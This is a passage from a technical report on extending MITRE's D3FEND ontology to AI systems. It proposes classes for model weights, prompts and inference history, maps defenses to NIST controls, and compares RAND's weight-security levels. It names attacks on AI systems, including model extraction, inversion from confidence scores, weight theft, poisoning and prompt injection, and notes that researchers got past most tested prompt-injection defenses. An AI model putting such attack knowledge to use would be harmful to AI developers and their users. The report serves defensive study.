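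The remaining six techniques do need new classes. They cover the collection of models and data, three kinds of extraction through an inference interface, and two ways to get access to a model. Counting empty entries therefore exaggerates how much vocabulary is missing, but it fairly measures how little D3FEND currently helps someone who starts from ATLAS.

### The extensions for factories and spacecraft

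Operational technology (OT) means computers that control physical processes, such as the controllers in a factory or water plant. MITRE says it often received requests to apply D3FEND to OT, and it released an OT extension in December 2025. MITRE's undated *D3FEND for OT* and *D3FEND for Space* list what the OT and space extensions added.

| | Operational technology | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2025 | 2026 |
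| New artifacts and events | 37 entries, four of which have another 104 subclasses | 51 artifacts and 24 events |
| New defenses | 17 | 3 |
| Source of attacks | ATT&CK for ICS | SPARTA |
| Funding | NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Warfare Directorate | US Space Force's 6th Sustainment Squadron |

An event in D3FEND is something that happens to an artifact, such as a timer expiring. MITRE (2025) names the two offices that sponsor D3FEND in general as funders of the OT work. The Space Force squadron is a new sponsor interested in one subject.

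The space extension added 75 artifacts and events but only three defenses, though existing defenses also apply to the new artifacts. Many of its classes, such as Clock, Receiver and Wired Link, aren't specific to space. An AI extension could not reuse existing defenses as much, because few of them suit objects such as prompts.

Both extensions add to the main ontology. The space extension also builds on the OT one, and MITRE describes its approach as using "precise artifacts, not broad subsystem labels". Applying that approach to AI rules out a single AI System class. An attack on an AI system could involve a stolen file, a poisoned dataset or a malicious web page, so an engineer couldn't tell from a link to the whole system which part to protect.

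The OT extension separates the parts of a controller in a way that suits models too.

| Part of an industrial controller | D3FEND class | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The stored program | OT Control Program | The weights file |
| The running instructions | OT Control Logic Process | The serving process |
| The values it works with | OT Logic Variable | The weights and other numbers in memory |
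| The messages it receives | OT Protocol Message | Prompts |

The defenses differ accordingly. For example, OT Variable Access Restriction *restricts* both OT Logic Variable and OT Write Command, so it protects the values in a running controller. A defense for the stored program might not protect those values.

AI developers can already use some of the OT defenses. For example, Physical Enclosure Hardening *hardens* a Computer Enclosure, which is relevant to attacks such as TEE.fail that require attaching a device to a server's memory. But D3FEND has no AI extension to connect these defenses to AI hardware. MITRE's July 2026 site guide lists only OT and space as special domains.

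Linking artifacts to attack techniques can take months, even with funding. MITRE released the OT extension in December 2025 but didn't list artifact links for most of ATT&CK for ICS until July 2026. The links for ATLAS could take at least as long, especially without a sponsor who wants them.

### A worked extension for model weights

AML.T0035 is a good technique to start with, because it covers attackers who gather models. As of 26 August 2026, MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* defines it as collecting models, datasets and records of interactions with a model, either to steal them or to prepare another attack. To connect it to D3FEND's defenses, an editor needs to add two statements:

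1. Every model weights file is a file.
2. AI Artifact Collection accesses at least one model weights file.

In logical notation, these are

$$\text{ModelWeightsFile} \sqsubseteq \text{File}$$

$$\text{AML.T0035} \sqsubseteq \exists\,\text{accesses}.\text{ModelWeightsFile}$$

The symbol $\exists$ stands for the "some values from" restriction that D3FEND uses throughout. In Turtle, one of the formats in which MITRE publishes the ontology, the same statements look like this:

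```
ai:ModelWeightsFile a owl:Class ;
    rdfs:subClassOf d3f:File ;
    rdfs:label "Model Weights File" .

d3f:AML.T0035 rdfs:subClassOf [
    a owl:Restriction ;
    owl:onProperty d3f:accesses ;
    owl:someValuesFrom ai:ModelWeightsFile ] .
```

The prefix `d3f:` marks MITRE's terms, and `ai:` marks the new one. D3FEND's inference rule can now link AI Artifact Collection to any defense recorded against File. For example, File Encryption *encrypts* a File, and AI Artifact Collection *accesses* a Model Weights File, which is a kind of File, so File Encryption may counter the attack.

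#### What the query would return

The Aerospace Corporation's copy of the D3FEND class *File* from September 2025 lists ten defenses, the same ten graded in the section on checkpoint stores. The query for AML.T0035 would return these ten suggestions instead of none, and the useful ones are again File Encryption, Local File Permissions and Decoy File.

As of May 2026, D3FEND's File Encryption entry warns that private keys must be moved between devices securely. This warning matters more for model weights, because a training job may run on hundreds of nodes and each key could have to be moved to many of them.

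A May 2024 version of MITRE's *File Eviction* is mostly about removing an attacker's files, but it also notes that deleted data may remain on a disk and that shredding tools may be needed to remove it completely. This matters for old checkpoints because a long training run can leave dozens of them, and an attacker needs to find only one that wasn't properly erased.

The query might also return Restore File. MITRE's *Restore File*, from September 2026, lists a very broad range of related attacks, including Rootkit, Masquerading and Process Injection, which suggests that its artifact is File or something similar. Restoring a file is a good response to tampering, but it does nothing about a copy an attacker has already taken.

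#### What the new class adds

All ten defenses come from File, so a developer could already get them by looking up ATT&CK's T1005, theft of data from a local system. The main benefit of the new class is that defenses specific to weights can be attached to it. Suppose an editor adds two:

- Weight Export Approval *restricts* a Model Weights File. A second person has to approve any copy that leaves the cluster.
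- Model Signature Verification *verifies* a Model Weights File. The loader checks who signed it.

D3FEND would return both for AML.T0035, even though only the first helps against theft, because the inference rule ignores the verbs. A more precise artifact removes suggestions meant for other kinds of files, but it can't separate defenses against theft from defenses against tampering when both act on the same file.

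D3FEND wouldn't return either of the new defenses for T1005, because the rule passes defenses only from a class to its subclasses. This suits a hospital that has no models, but an AI developer looking up T1005 would have to look up AML.T0035 as well.

### Weights outside the file

None of the file defenses protects the copy of the weights in a serving node's GPU memory. A new class for files can't cover that copy either, because a region of memory isn't a kind of file in an ontology.

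Placing a single Model Weights class under both File and Memory Block would be a mistake, because each copy of the weights would then be both a file and a block of memory. D3FEND would then suggest file permissions for the copy on the GPU. The definition could also contradict the rest of the ontology, because version 1.4.0 declares some core classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to two of them.

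D3FEND's list includes Digital Information and Digital Information Bearer, which offer a cleaner solution. Model Weights could be a kind of information, contained in either a file or a region of memory. The drawback is that D3FEND's inference rule follows subclasses and not containment. An attack on Model Weights would therefore get none of the defenses recorded against File unless MITRE added a second rule:

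$$\text{associated-with}(o,m)\;\wedge\;\text{contains}(a,m)\;\wedge\;\text{associated-with}(d,b)\;\wedge\;a \sqsubseteq b\;\Rightarrow\;\text{may-counter}(d,o)$$

Here $m$ is the information and $a$ is the thing that contains it. The rule would work for weights, but it would also apply to the rest of D3FEND. Because almost every digital object is inside something else, the rule would lengthen many of D3FEND's already long lists. Linking the attack separately to the file and to the copy in memory is less elegant but safer.

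MITRE's *Extract AI Model* (AML.T0024.002, undated) covers distillation, which an attacker can do without either copy of the weights. The object to watch is the attacker's full request history across all their accounts.

MITRE's *Invert AI Model* (AML.T0024.001, undated) needs another class. The attacker reconstructs private training data from the confidence scores a model returns with its answers. Each response leaks information, so one defense is to remove or round the scores. A single class for AI models would combine all these attacks and their defenses into one list.

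### A minimal set of classes

A new class is worth adding only if it changes which defenses an engineer would consider. By that test, seven new classes are enough to start.

| New class | Parent | Attack to link | Defense to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Weights File | File | AI Artifact Collection *accesses* it | Approval of exports |
| Loaded Model Weights | Memory Block | AI Artifact Collection *accesses* it | Confidential computing |
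| Training Data File | File | AI Artifact Collection *accesses* it; Poison Training Data *modifies* it | Signed records of where data came from |
| Prompt | Digital Information | LLM Prompt Injection *modifies* it | Prompt filtering |
| Model Response | Digital Information | Invert AI Model *accesses* it | Removal of confidence scores |
| Inference History | Digital Information | Extract AI Model *produces* it | Analysis of linked accounts |
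| Training Job | Digital Artifact | Deploy Container *creates* it | Admission policy |

Each row gives the statements an editor would write. The first row adds a defense to the two statements from the worked example. Deploy Container is an ATT&CK technique, and the other attacks come from ATLAS.

Only the two file classes would inherit defenses that are clearly useful. The other classes need new defenses, so an AI extension would resemble the OT extension, which added 17, more than the space extension. Several of the defenses in the table aren't reliable yet, particularly prompt filtering. D3FEND includes methods without proof that they work, so these could still be added, but developers would be wrong to take an entry as a recommendation.

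**Inference History** shows why the choice of parent matters. MITRE's OT extension links Log to Application Performance Monitoring and Application Exception Monitoring, which watch for slow or failing programs in industrial equipment. If Inference History were made a kind of Log because operators keep request records in logs, D3FEND would list both as defenses against model extraction. Neither would detect it, because a distiller's requests don't slow the program or make it fail.

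**Training Job** has no close parent for a similar reason. If it were a kind of Process, D3FEND's countermeasures for it would include ending a process on one node, which may not stop the job. Scheduled Job isn't a suitable parent either, because it is meant for tools like cron.

Some obvious candidates, such as checkpoints and embeddings, aren't in the table. A checkpoint needs much the same protection as any other weights file, so adding a separate class for it can wait. Embeddings can reveal the text they represent. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92 percent of short texts exactly from their embeddings. Embeddings therefore need the same protection as the original documents, and the existing database classes can cover those stored in a database.

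Recording restricted loading as a defense for Deserialization Function would be simpler and more useful than adding a class for pickled models. MITRE's *Embed Malware* (undated) describes models packaged as a mixture of weights and instructions, and a class for them could have both Model Weights File and Executable File as parents. It would inherit the same fifteen defenses that D3FEND gave for web shells. Most of those come from File, though, and Executable Allowlisting normally checks which programs start, not which models an approved copy of Python loads.

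The new classes would also help with inventory. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* (undated) notes that many systems rely on the same models and so share their vulnerabilities. With a class for weights files, a company could record which of its products use which model. If someone found a flaw in a model, a query could return every affected product, including those whose use of AI isn't obvious. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* describes attackers who look for such products to gain indirect access to a model.

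### Ontologies from AI security research

Academic researchers have built their own ontologies of attacks on AI. In 2024, a group at KU Leuven converted ATT&CK and ATLAS into a form that reasoning software can use. ATLAS then had 46 techniques, 36 sub-techniques and 22 case studies. The group found ATLAS too general for automatic reasoning, partly because it described the details of real attacks in text written for people.

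Their main addition was a record of which attacks have broken which defenses. For each of about 60 research papers, they recorded the type of model, the data, what the attacker knows, and the ATLAS technique or mitigation involved.

An attacker can cause a model to misclassify an image by making small changes to it. One published defense averages every pixel with its neighbours to blur the image slightly before the model processes it. In another paper, researchers tested ten methods for detecting manipulated images and evaded all of them. If an ontology links defenses to the attacks that beat them, an engineer can search for defenses that no recorded attack has broken under similar conditions.

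D3FEND would benefit from a similar record of which defenses have been broken. Its basic rule matches defenses to attacks by their artifacts, so it can suggest a defense that researchers broke years ago. This matters most for prompt injection, where Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past most of the 12 defenses they tested. An unbroken defense may not have been tested seriously, so the search results would also need to show how many times researchers have tried to break it.

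The KU Leuven group tested their ontology with queries about broken defenses, particular kinds of data and attackers with limited knowledge of the model. They also built a prototype web service so that other security tools could use the ontology. The tests and prototype show that the approach is feasible, but not that engineers who use it choose better defenses. The 60 papers it covers are a small part of the literature, and someone has to keep reading and describing new ones.

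Foundjem and colleagues automated some of that reading in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025). They collected 93 threats (26 from ATLAS, 12 from an AI incident database and 55 from research papers). A system based on GPT-4o then searched more than 300 articles and helped build a graph connecting attack methods, vulnerabilities and stages of a model's life. The team also examined 854 code repositories, which ties the graph to software that people use.

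Automatic reading could help D3FEND keep up with ATLAS, but a person should check each link, because one wrong link to a broad class can add a dozen irrelevant defenses.

### A shared or a private extension

An AI developer can add the seven classes to its own copy of D3FEND, which is faster, or propose them to MITRE. MITRE's diagramming tool, D3FEND CAD, has supported ontology extensions since July 2026. MITRE's *Getting Started with D3FEND for OT* describes a procedure that would also work for AI. The user adds the main artifacts to a diagram, connects them with the right relations, and has the tool suggest attacks and defenses.

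The cost comes later. MITRE has released six new versions of the ontology since 1.0.0 in December 2024, or one every three to four months. A release can rename or reorganise classes, as happened to Telecommand, and a private extension that refers to an old name may stop returning results without an error message. After each update, the developer should:

1. Run a reasoner, software that checks the ontology for contradictions.
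2. Look up a few attacks with known answers, such as AML.T0035, and check that File Encryption still appears.
3. Look up some attacks that have nothing to do with AI and check that the extension hasn't changed their results.

A private vocabulary also works against D3FEND's primary goal, which, according to MITRE's project page, is to help standardize how people describe defensive technology. If every AI company has its own name for a weights file, a vendor can't state once for all its customers which of its products protect such files, and two companies can't easily compare their defenses.

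It makes sense to publish the general classes but keep diagrams of a company's own cluster private. An attacker learns nothing from a public statement that model weights are stored in files and loaded into memory, but a diagram may show which account can read the newest checkpoint.

MITRE invites contributions, including through a notice on each empty ATLAS entry. The nine links to existing classes are a good first proposal, because they need no new definitions and reviewers can judge each one separately. The seven new classes would take longer, since people from different companies would have to agree on what counts as a prompt or a training job. A full AI extension would probably need a sponsor, as the OT and space extensions did.

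Developers can use the classes privately under their own prefix without waiting for that agreement, as in the worked example, and propose them to MITRE at the same time. If MITRE later adds its own class for weights files, developers can connect their private diagrams to the public version by adding one line that declares the two classes equivalent.

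## Selecting controls with D3FEND

More artifact links would make D3FEND return more defenses, but a security team still has to choose which ones to pay for and maintain. The team usually records its choices in a list of controls, which are safeguards that a company commits to keep in place and an auditor can check. Many organisations take their controls from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. D3FEND can supply candidates for the list, but the team has to find out elsewhere what each defense costs and how well it works.

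### A procedure in seven steps

1. List the assets that need protection.
2. Give each asset one or more D3FEND artifact classes.
3. List the attacks on it from ATT&CK and ATLAS.
4. Query D3FEND for defenses against each attack.
5. Remove the defenses that don't fit the asset.
6. Translate the rest into NIST controls.
7. Record the attacks that returned nothing, with the name of someone who will deal with each.

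For step 6, MITRE publishes a table that connects D3FEND techniques to revision 5 of the NIST catalogue (*Mappings*). A second table covers the Pentagon's Control Correlation Identifiers, which split broad requirements into single statements that an auditor can check. The team should also record the ontology version it queried so that it can repeat the query after an update.

### A run on service account credentials

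Suppose the training jobs on a cluster share one cloud service account. The account's access key is stored in a file in each job's container and grants read and write access to one project's checkpoints.

**Steps 1 and 2.** D3FEND has a class for each of the asset's three parts. The account is a Service Account, the key is a Credential, and the copy in the container is a File.

**Steps 3 and 4.** An intruder could read the key, use it from another machine, or add a second key to the account. Earlier sections traced the links for all three attacks.

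| Attack | Artifact | Defenses returned |
|---|---|---|
| Run commands in a job's container and read the key (T1609) | None (August 2026) | None |
| Use the key elsewhere (T1078.004) | Cloud User Account (2023) | Account Locking and Agent Authentication, among others |
| Add a second key (T1098.001) | Credential (undated) | Nine |

**Step 5.** Seven of these eleven defenses are worth keeping.

| Defense | Decision | Reason |
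|---|---|---|
| Credential Revocation | Keep | Stops a stolen or added key from working |
| Credential Rotation | Keep | Limits how long a stolen key works |
| Reissue Credential | Keep | Gives the jobs a new key after revocation |
| Authentication Cache Invalidation | Keep | Ends sessions that the intruder has already opened |
| Credential Compromise Scope Analysis | Keep | Shows which other keys the intruder could have read |
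| Decoy User Credential | Keep | No real job uses a fake key, so any use is an alarm |
| Account Locking | Keep for emergencies | Stops the intruder, but also every job on the account |
| Multi-factor Authentication | Remove | No person is present to give a second proof |
| Credential Transmission Scoping | Remove | The intruder reads the key from a file, not from network traffic |
| Agent Authentication | Remove | Too general; the store already checks the key |
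| Credential Hardening | Remove | A parent category; the team needs a specific technique |

D3FEND returned Decoy User Credential for the third attack, but this defense does little there. It works much better against the first attack, for which D3FEND returned nothing. The team should therefore judge each defense against every attack on the asset.

**Step 6.** The matches below are based on the definitions of the NIST controls, so the team should check them against MITRE's table. The commitments are examples.

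| Defense | NIST control | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Revocation, Credential Rotation, Reissue Credential | IA-5, Authenticator Management | Keys expire after one hour; staff can replace one within 15 minutes |
| Authentication Cache Invalidation | IA-5(13), Expiration of Cached Authenticators | Revoking a key also ends its sessions |
| Account Locking | AC-2, Account Management | Two named people can lock the account |
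| Credential Compromise Scope Analysis | IR-4, Incident Handling | The team keeps a list of the keys in each container |
| Decoy User Credential | SC-26, Decoys | Any use of the fake key alerts the person on call |

Four of the seven defenses fall under IA-5, a very broad control. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-5 Mappings* includes passwords, certificates, biometrics and ID badges in the control's scope. A company could cite its minimum password length as evidence for IA-5 and still have no way to revoke a job's key. Writing the D3FEND technique next to the NIST number avoids this, because the technique specifies the mechanism.

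**Step 7.** The team adds T1609 to the list of gaps. It can use Kubernetes role-based permissions to restrict who may run commands in containers, and look the technique up again after the next release.

The results also lack the most useful control for this asset, which is to give the account as few permissions as possible. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends this for service accounts in its mapping of another control list. Its NIST mapping also links least privilege (AC-6) to a related attack, the theft of credentials from an operating system. The Center also links that attack to IA-2, which covers the identification of an organisation's users, but IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication, is the better match for programs.

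### No ranking, cost or strength

This procedure produces the seven defenses in no particular order. *Deep Dive into the NSA Funded MITRE D3FEND Framework* (Das, 2021), published a month after the launch, explains that D3FEND is not intended to "prioritize, prescribe, or characterize the efficacy" of countermeasures. The security company Bitdefender reads it the same way, and SPARTA's *D3FEND Techniques* adds that D3FEND doesn't prescribe how to implement a countermeasure. MITRE's site describes a larger ambition in Singer's article *D3FEND Knowledge Graph Guides Security Architects to Design Better Cyber Defenses*. Singer expects that D3FEND could support a deeper understanding of a system's defenses "once fully realized".

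The tactics do imply a rough order. A defender can't evict an intruder without first detecting one, as Kaloroumakis and Smith point out, and should ideally harden a system before anyone breaks in. For the service account, this favours short-lived keys over relying on revocation, because they limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

Cost can change the decision too. Locking the service account takes seconds, but the training job then can't save its next checkpoint. If 1,024 GPUs sit idle for an hour while engineers set up a new account, the company loses about $3,100 to $4,100 at $3 to $4 per GPU-hour. Replacing only the key would cost much less if the job can load a new key without restarting.

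#### Why counting covered attacks misleads

Security teams often summarise their defenses as a coverage score:

$$C = \frac{\text{attacks with at least one defense in place}}{\text{attacks on the list}}$$

Suppose one company replaces its keys every 90 days and another every hour. Both have implemented D3FEND's Credential Rotation technique, so they get the same score. The table shows how much data an intruder could download at 1 gigabit per second with a key stolen at a random moment, stopping when the key expires.

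| Key lifetime | Average time left | Chance of copying a 140 GB model | Chance of copying a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 69% | 0% |

Rotating the keys hourly protects the larger model well but the smaller one poorly, and it doesn't protect either from an intruder who stays in the container and reads each new key.

A coverage score also rises when a team adds defenses that D3FEND links to broad classes, such as File Encryption, which it lists against web shells. A team trying to raise its score at the lowest cost would buy general file defenses and neglect narrow ones that work.

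A more useful estimate is the loss that a company should still expect each year:

$$R = \sum_o p_o L_o \prod_d (1 - s_{od})$$

Here $p_o$ is the yearly probability that someone tries attack $o$, $L_o$ is the loss if it succeeds, and $s_{od}$ is the share of attempts that defense $d$ stops. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of being tried in a given year and would cost $50 million if it succeeded, a defense that stops a tenth of attempts leaves an expected yearly loss of $4.5 million, while one that stops nine tenths leaves $500,000, even though both add the same amount to the coverage score.

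D3FEND provides none of the three numbers, and most companies can only guess at them. The formula also treats defenses as independent, which is too optimistic when an intruder with administrator rights can switch off several at once. But even rough guesses are better than a count, because colleagues can see and argue about them.

Other mappings have the same weakness. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) scored NIST controls by the ATT&CK techniques they mitigate, but the paper notes that the underlying mapping can't show whether a control stops a technique fully or partially. The study also left out cost, which the paper describes as "a very important issue" in choosing controls.

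### MITRE's tools

#### The CAD diagramming tool

CAD, which MITRE expands as "Cyber Attack Defense", runs in a web browser. Its diagrams have nodes for attacks, artifacts and countermeasures. MITRE's *D3FEND CAD User Guide* describes several functions that help with the selection procedure.

Right-clicking an attack brings up its artifacts and defenses, which covers step 4. Right-clicking an artifact brings up the attacks on it, so a team can start from Credential and find attacks it missed in step 3. This won't find T1609, because it has no artifacts.

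Users can also write their own queries against the ontology or their own diagram in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, and save the results as a spreadsheet file. For example, a query could list every account in the diagram that can read a checkpoint store.

If D3FEND has no suitable class, the user types a new name that begins with a colon, such as `:ModelWeightsFile`. CAD can export additions like this as an extension file to submit to MITRE. Another function checks every connection that uses D3FEND's terms, and colours it green if the ontology implies it and red if it doesn't. A red connection may be a mistake or a fact missing from the ontology, so a person still has to look at it.

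CAD can also display a risk matrix that sorts nodes by likelihood and impact, both of which the user must enter. Nodes can hold other properties, such as a key's one-hour lifetime, but D3FEND's inferences don't use them. CAD began preserving these properties through export to Turtle and back in March 2026, according to the change log in MITRE's *D3FEND Resources*, so teams with older diagrams should check that the properties survived.

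CAD can encode a whole diagram of up to about 20 nodes and connections in a web link. Anyone with the link can view the diagram, so the company shouldn't use this feature to send a plan of its service accounts to outsiders.

#### Text extractors

MITRE also provides tools that identify catalogue entries in ordinary text. The ATT&CK Extractor finds attack techniques in a report and recommends D3FEND countermeasures, while the D3FEND Extractor finds countermeasures and identifies related attack techniques. Other extractors find artifacts or software weaknesses, and the Universal Extractor finds attacks, defenses and artifacts together.

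An AI developer could paste a report on the ShadowRay campaigns into the D3FEND Extractor to get a first list of attacks for step 3. Given a product description, the Extractor may also show which defensive techniques a vendor claims its product provides. Tools like this save typing, but they can't fill gaps in the ontology, such as the missing artifact for T1530.

#### The mapping from ATT&CK mitigations

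When a query returns nothing, the main alternative is MITRE's hand-made mapping from ATT&CK mitigations to D3FEND techniques. An undated version of the mapping lists 42 mitigations, 35 of which map to at least one technique. A team that works only from D3FEND could forget the other seven.

| Mitigation | Why it has no D3FEND technique |
|---|---|
| User Training | Outside D3FEND's scope |
| Threat Intelligence Program | Outside D3FEND's scope |
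| Data Backup, Remote Data Storage | Disaster recovery plans are outside its scope |
| Application Developer Guidance, Vulnerability Scanning | MITRE planned to cover them later |
| Do Not Mitigate | No comment given |

Staff training matters to an AI developer whose researchers can all read valuable keys. The exclusion of backups is partly out of date because D3FEND now has a Restore tactic. But restoring a checkpoint requires a copy that the intruder couldn't delete, and the team still has to plan for that copy.

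Some of the 35 translations don't preserve the original advice. For theft from cloud storage, ATT&CK's User Account Management mitigation recommends narrow permissions and temporary tokens, which is what the service account needs. The mapping connects that mitigation to Local File Permissions, System Call Filtering and System Configuration Permissions. All three apply to operating systems, and none limits what a cloud key can access. Privileged Account Management is mapped to two kinds of account monitoring and to Strong Password Policy, which is irrelevant to a randomly generated key.

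The team should therefore read ATT&CK's original text before it follows the mapping.

### Studies that select defenses with D3FEND

#### ISADM and the banking system

*ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed selection method built on D3FEND. The method combines ATT&CK and D3FEND with STRIDE, a Microsoft method that sorts threats to each part of a system into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

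They applied it to a fictitious bank.

1. They drew the bank's systems and the data flows between them, then used STRIDE to list the threats to each part.
2. They searched ATT&CK for groups that attack banks and found 16.
3. They scored each attack technique by how many of the 16 groups use it. Malicious File scored 16, Spearphishing Attachment 15 and PowerShell 13.
4. They matched the techniques to the STRIDE threats and kept those that scored at least 5.
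5. They looked up defenses for these techniques in D3FEND.

The scores rank attacks, but the resulting table groups its 27 D3FEND measures by tactic without ranking them. One measure is File Encryption, which D3FEND links to spearphishing because the email is a file. Encrypting an email doesn't stop an employee from opening its attachment. The table also labels D3-AH as "Access Hardening", although MITRE uses that code for Application Hardening, so a team that copied the table could look for the wrong product.

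Hasan and colleagues then tested the method on the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank. The attackers sent phishing emails, stole credentials for the international payment network SWIFT, and ordered 35 transfers worth $951 million. Five went through, and about $81 million disappeared into casinos in the Philippines. ISADM's two highest-scoring techniques, phishing attachments and malicious files, were both central to the attack.

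This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew how the theft had happened. ATT&CK attributes the theft to APT38, one of the 16 groups used to calculate the scores, so the method was partly predicting an event already in its data. A fairer test would leave APT38 out or use an attack that happened after the scoring.

The team also tried multiplying each frequency score by an impact rating from 1 to 5. The results depend heavily on small differences in the inputs. File Deletion has a frequency score of 8 in the bank model but 5 in the Bangladesh Bank case. With an impact rating of 4, the score of 5 ranks it fourth of five techniques, behind the use of stolen accounts, while a score of 8 would rank it third.

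ISADM would need changes before an AI developer could rely on it. Hasan and colleagues largely left cloud services out of their model because cloud set-ups vary widely. Attack frequency is also a poor measure of risk for new targets. Many known groups attack banks, but few public cases involve the theft of model weights, so the worst attack on an AI developer could fall below the threshold. An impact rating would help if the team applied it before discarding low-scoring attacks.

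The Bangladesh Bank case shows that the method can identify likely attacks. It doesn't show whether the chosen defenses would have stopped the theft, what they would have cost, or whether a team without ISADM would have chosen differently.

#### Automated response

Huang and colleagues (July 2025) used D3FEND to choose responses during an attack. Their system takes a security alert already labeled with an ATT&CK technique, queries D3FEND for defenses, and keeps only those that act on something the alert identifies, such as a particular file or address.

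They also added a filter that D3FEND's basic inference rule lacks, by checking whether the verbs make sense together.

| Response | Attack changes an object | Attack creates one | Attack uses one | Attack removes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evict | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isolate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

For example, it makes no sense to restore a malicious connection that the attacker created, so the filter removes that option. It would also improve the credential results. Adding a second key creates a Credential, so the filter would drop Reissue Credential, a Restore technique, as an answer to that attack. It would rightly keep Credential Revocation, an Evict technique. But the filter covers only these three tactics, so it wouldn't help with hardening, detection or decoys.

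The filter doesn't rank the remaining responses. In one example, an attacker tampers with the login system of a Linux machine, and D3FEND offers four responses. Huang and colleagues think experts would probably rank System Call Filtering first, then Process Termination, File Eviction and Host Reboot. D3FEND has no data to produce this order. Their design leaves the ranking to a planning algorithm that weighs each action's security benefit against its operating cost, and someone has to supply both values.

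In a test, Huang and colleagues set up a small Kubernetes cluster and infected one pod with a script that kept contacting the attacker's server. They blocked the traffic, then deleted the malicious file, and report that both measures worked. The test shows that software can carry out two D3FEND techniques on Kubernetes. They didn't evaluate the overall method, so there is no evidence yet on how often it would choose suitable controls or how much legitimate work it would interrupt.

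*A Decision Support System for Optimal Security Posture via Defensive Measures Prioritization* (Aksadi, 2025), a master's thesis from Turin, also covers ranking. It builds a framework on D3FEND and ATT&CK that recommends which defenses to adopt first, and applies it to case studies.

### No independent test of better choices

There appears to be no published independent test of whether security teams choose better defenses with D3FEND than without it. Kaloroumakis and Smith wrote in 2021 that validating D3FEND further would require using it successfully in real requirements analysis. They defined success as adoption by practitioners and a consensus that it is useful. MITRE has since reported more than 128,000 users of the website, which is good evidence of interest, but people can visit and even like the site without making better decisions.

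Researchers could run a proper test of D3FEND fairly simply by giving two groups of engineers the same cluster, budget and list of attacks, but giving only one group D3FEND. Both groups could use ATT&CK's mitigations, since most teams already have those. A red team (security staff who play the attacker) would then try to steal a test model from each design without knowing which group had made it. The researchers would compare how many attacks succeeded, what the defenses cost, and how long the engineers took to choose them.

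## D3FEND beside control lists written for AI systems

Several lists of safeguards name model weights, training pipelines or AI agents directly, so a security team doesn't have to start from D3FEND's general classes. Two come from MITRE, one from NIST (the US standards agency) and one from RAND (an American research organisation). Only RAND's list grades its advice by how capable the attacker is, which matters a great deal when the attacker might be a foreign government.

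### How the lists came about

ATLAS also contains mitigations. In version 2026.07 their IDs go up to AML.M0036, and MITRE tags them by type, such as policy or cybersecurity, and by the stages of a model's life where they apply. They vary in detail. Maintain AI Dataset Provenance is two sentences long, while AI Red Team, added in July 2026, is a full procedure for planning and running an exercise and fixing the problems found.

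The tags don't rank the mitigations or show which attackers each one would stop. ATLAS does rate its attacks by maturity, from feasible through demonstrated to realized, and in May 2026 MITRE (2026) announced a filter that sorts them by this rating. The rating is a poor guide to what governments can do, since many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of most attacks by well-resourced states.

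*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), also from MITRE, matches ATLAS threats to controls in the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. It divides an AI system into four elements (environment, platform, model and data) and lists controls for each threat to each element. For model exposure, its term for the theft of a model, the 36 entries contain only 15 different controls. Across all threats, it marks 100 controls as affected by AI. It also describes the risk that remains after a team applies the controls, which D3FEND doesn't do. Its matrix has no attacker levels, and most of the matrix's technical content is a control number beside a paragraph of general advice.

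NIST is writing its own additions to the catalogue, called overlays. An overlay adjusts standard controls for one kind of system. NIST (2026) set out the method in an outline that January:

1. Match the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI to SP 800-53 controls.
2. Assume that the organisation already has the standard controls for a system of moderate impact.
3. Adjust the controls for each use of AI.

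The outline covers predictive AI and gives forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants as examples. Neither resembles a frontier training cluster, and moderate impact is a low starting point for weights that a state wants to steal. NIST also plans a volume for AI developers and has proposed using it to link the catalogue to its guidance on secure development and on the misuse of powerful models (NIST, 2025).

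NIST hoped to publish the first two volumes as public drafts by June 2026. On 20 October, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project's web page, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. By then, an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the project had changed its acronym from COSAiS to COSIS. It may help to search for new drafts under both acronyms.

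### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) begins by defining five groups of attackers, from amateurs to the most important operations of the most capable states, and listing 38 ways to steal weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, many of whom helped score each attack's feasibility for each group from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

If $s_{v,k}$ is the score of attack $v$ for attacker group $k$, a defense against $v$ starts at security level

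$$\ell(v) = \min\{k : s_{v,k} > 1\}$$

So a defense belongs to the lowest level at which someone could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. The researchers then adjusted the levels in discussions with experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Example of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, with copies monitored |
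| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A restricted interface to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their normal operations | Hardware limits on output; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

This gives a company a rough idea of which safeguards to buy first and when to stop, which D3FEND can't provide. But the upper levels are based on opinion. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

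RAND drew on ATT&CK and ATLAS but decided not to organise its list around them, partly to spare readers outside cybersecurity the extra terminology. Many of its measures are short labels, such as "Significant investment in advanced security systems" at SL4, which two companies could meet with very different defences.

### Work on the highest level

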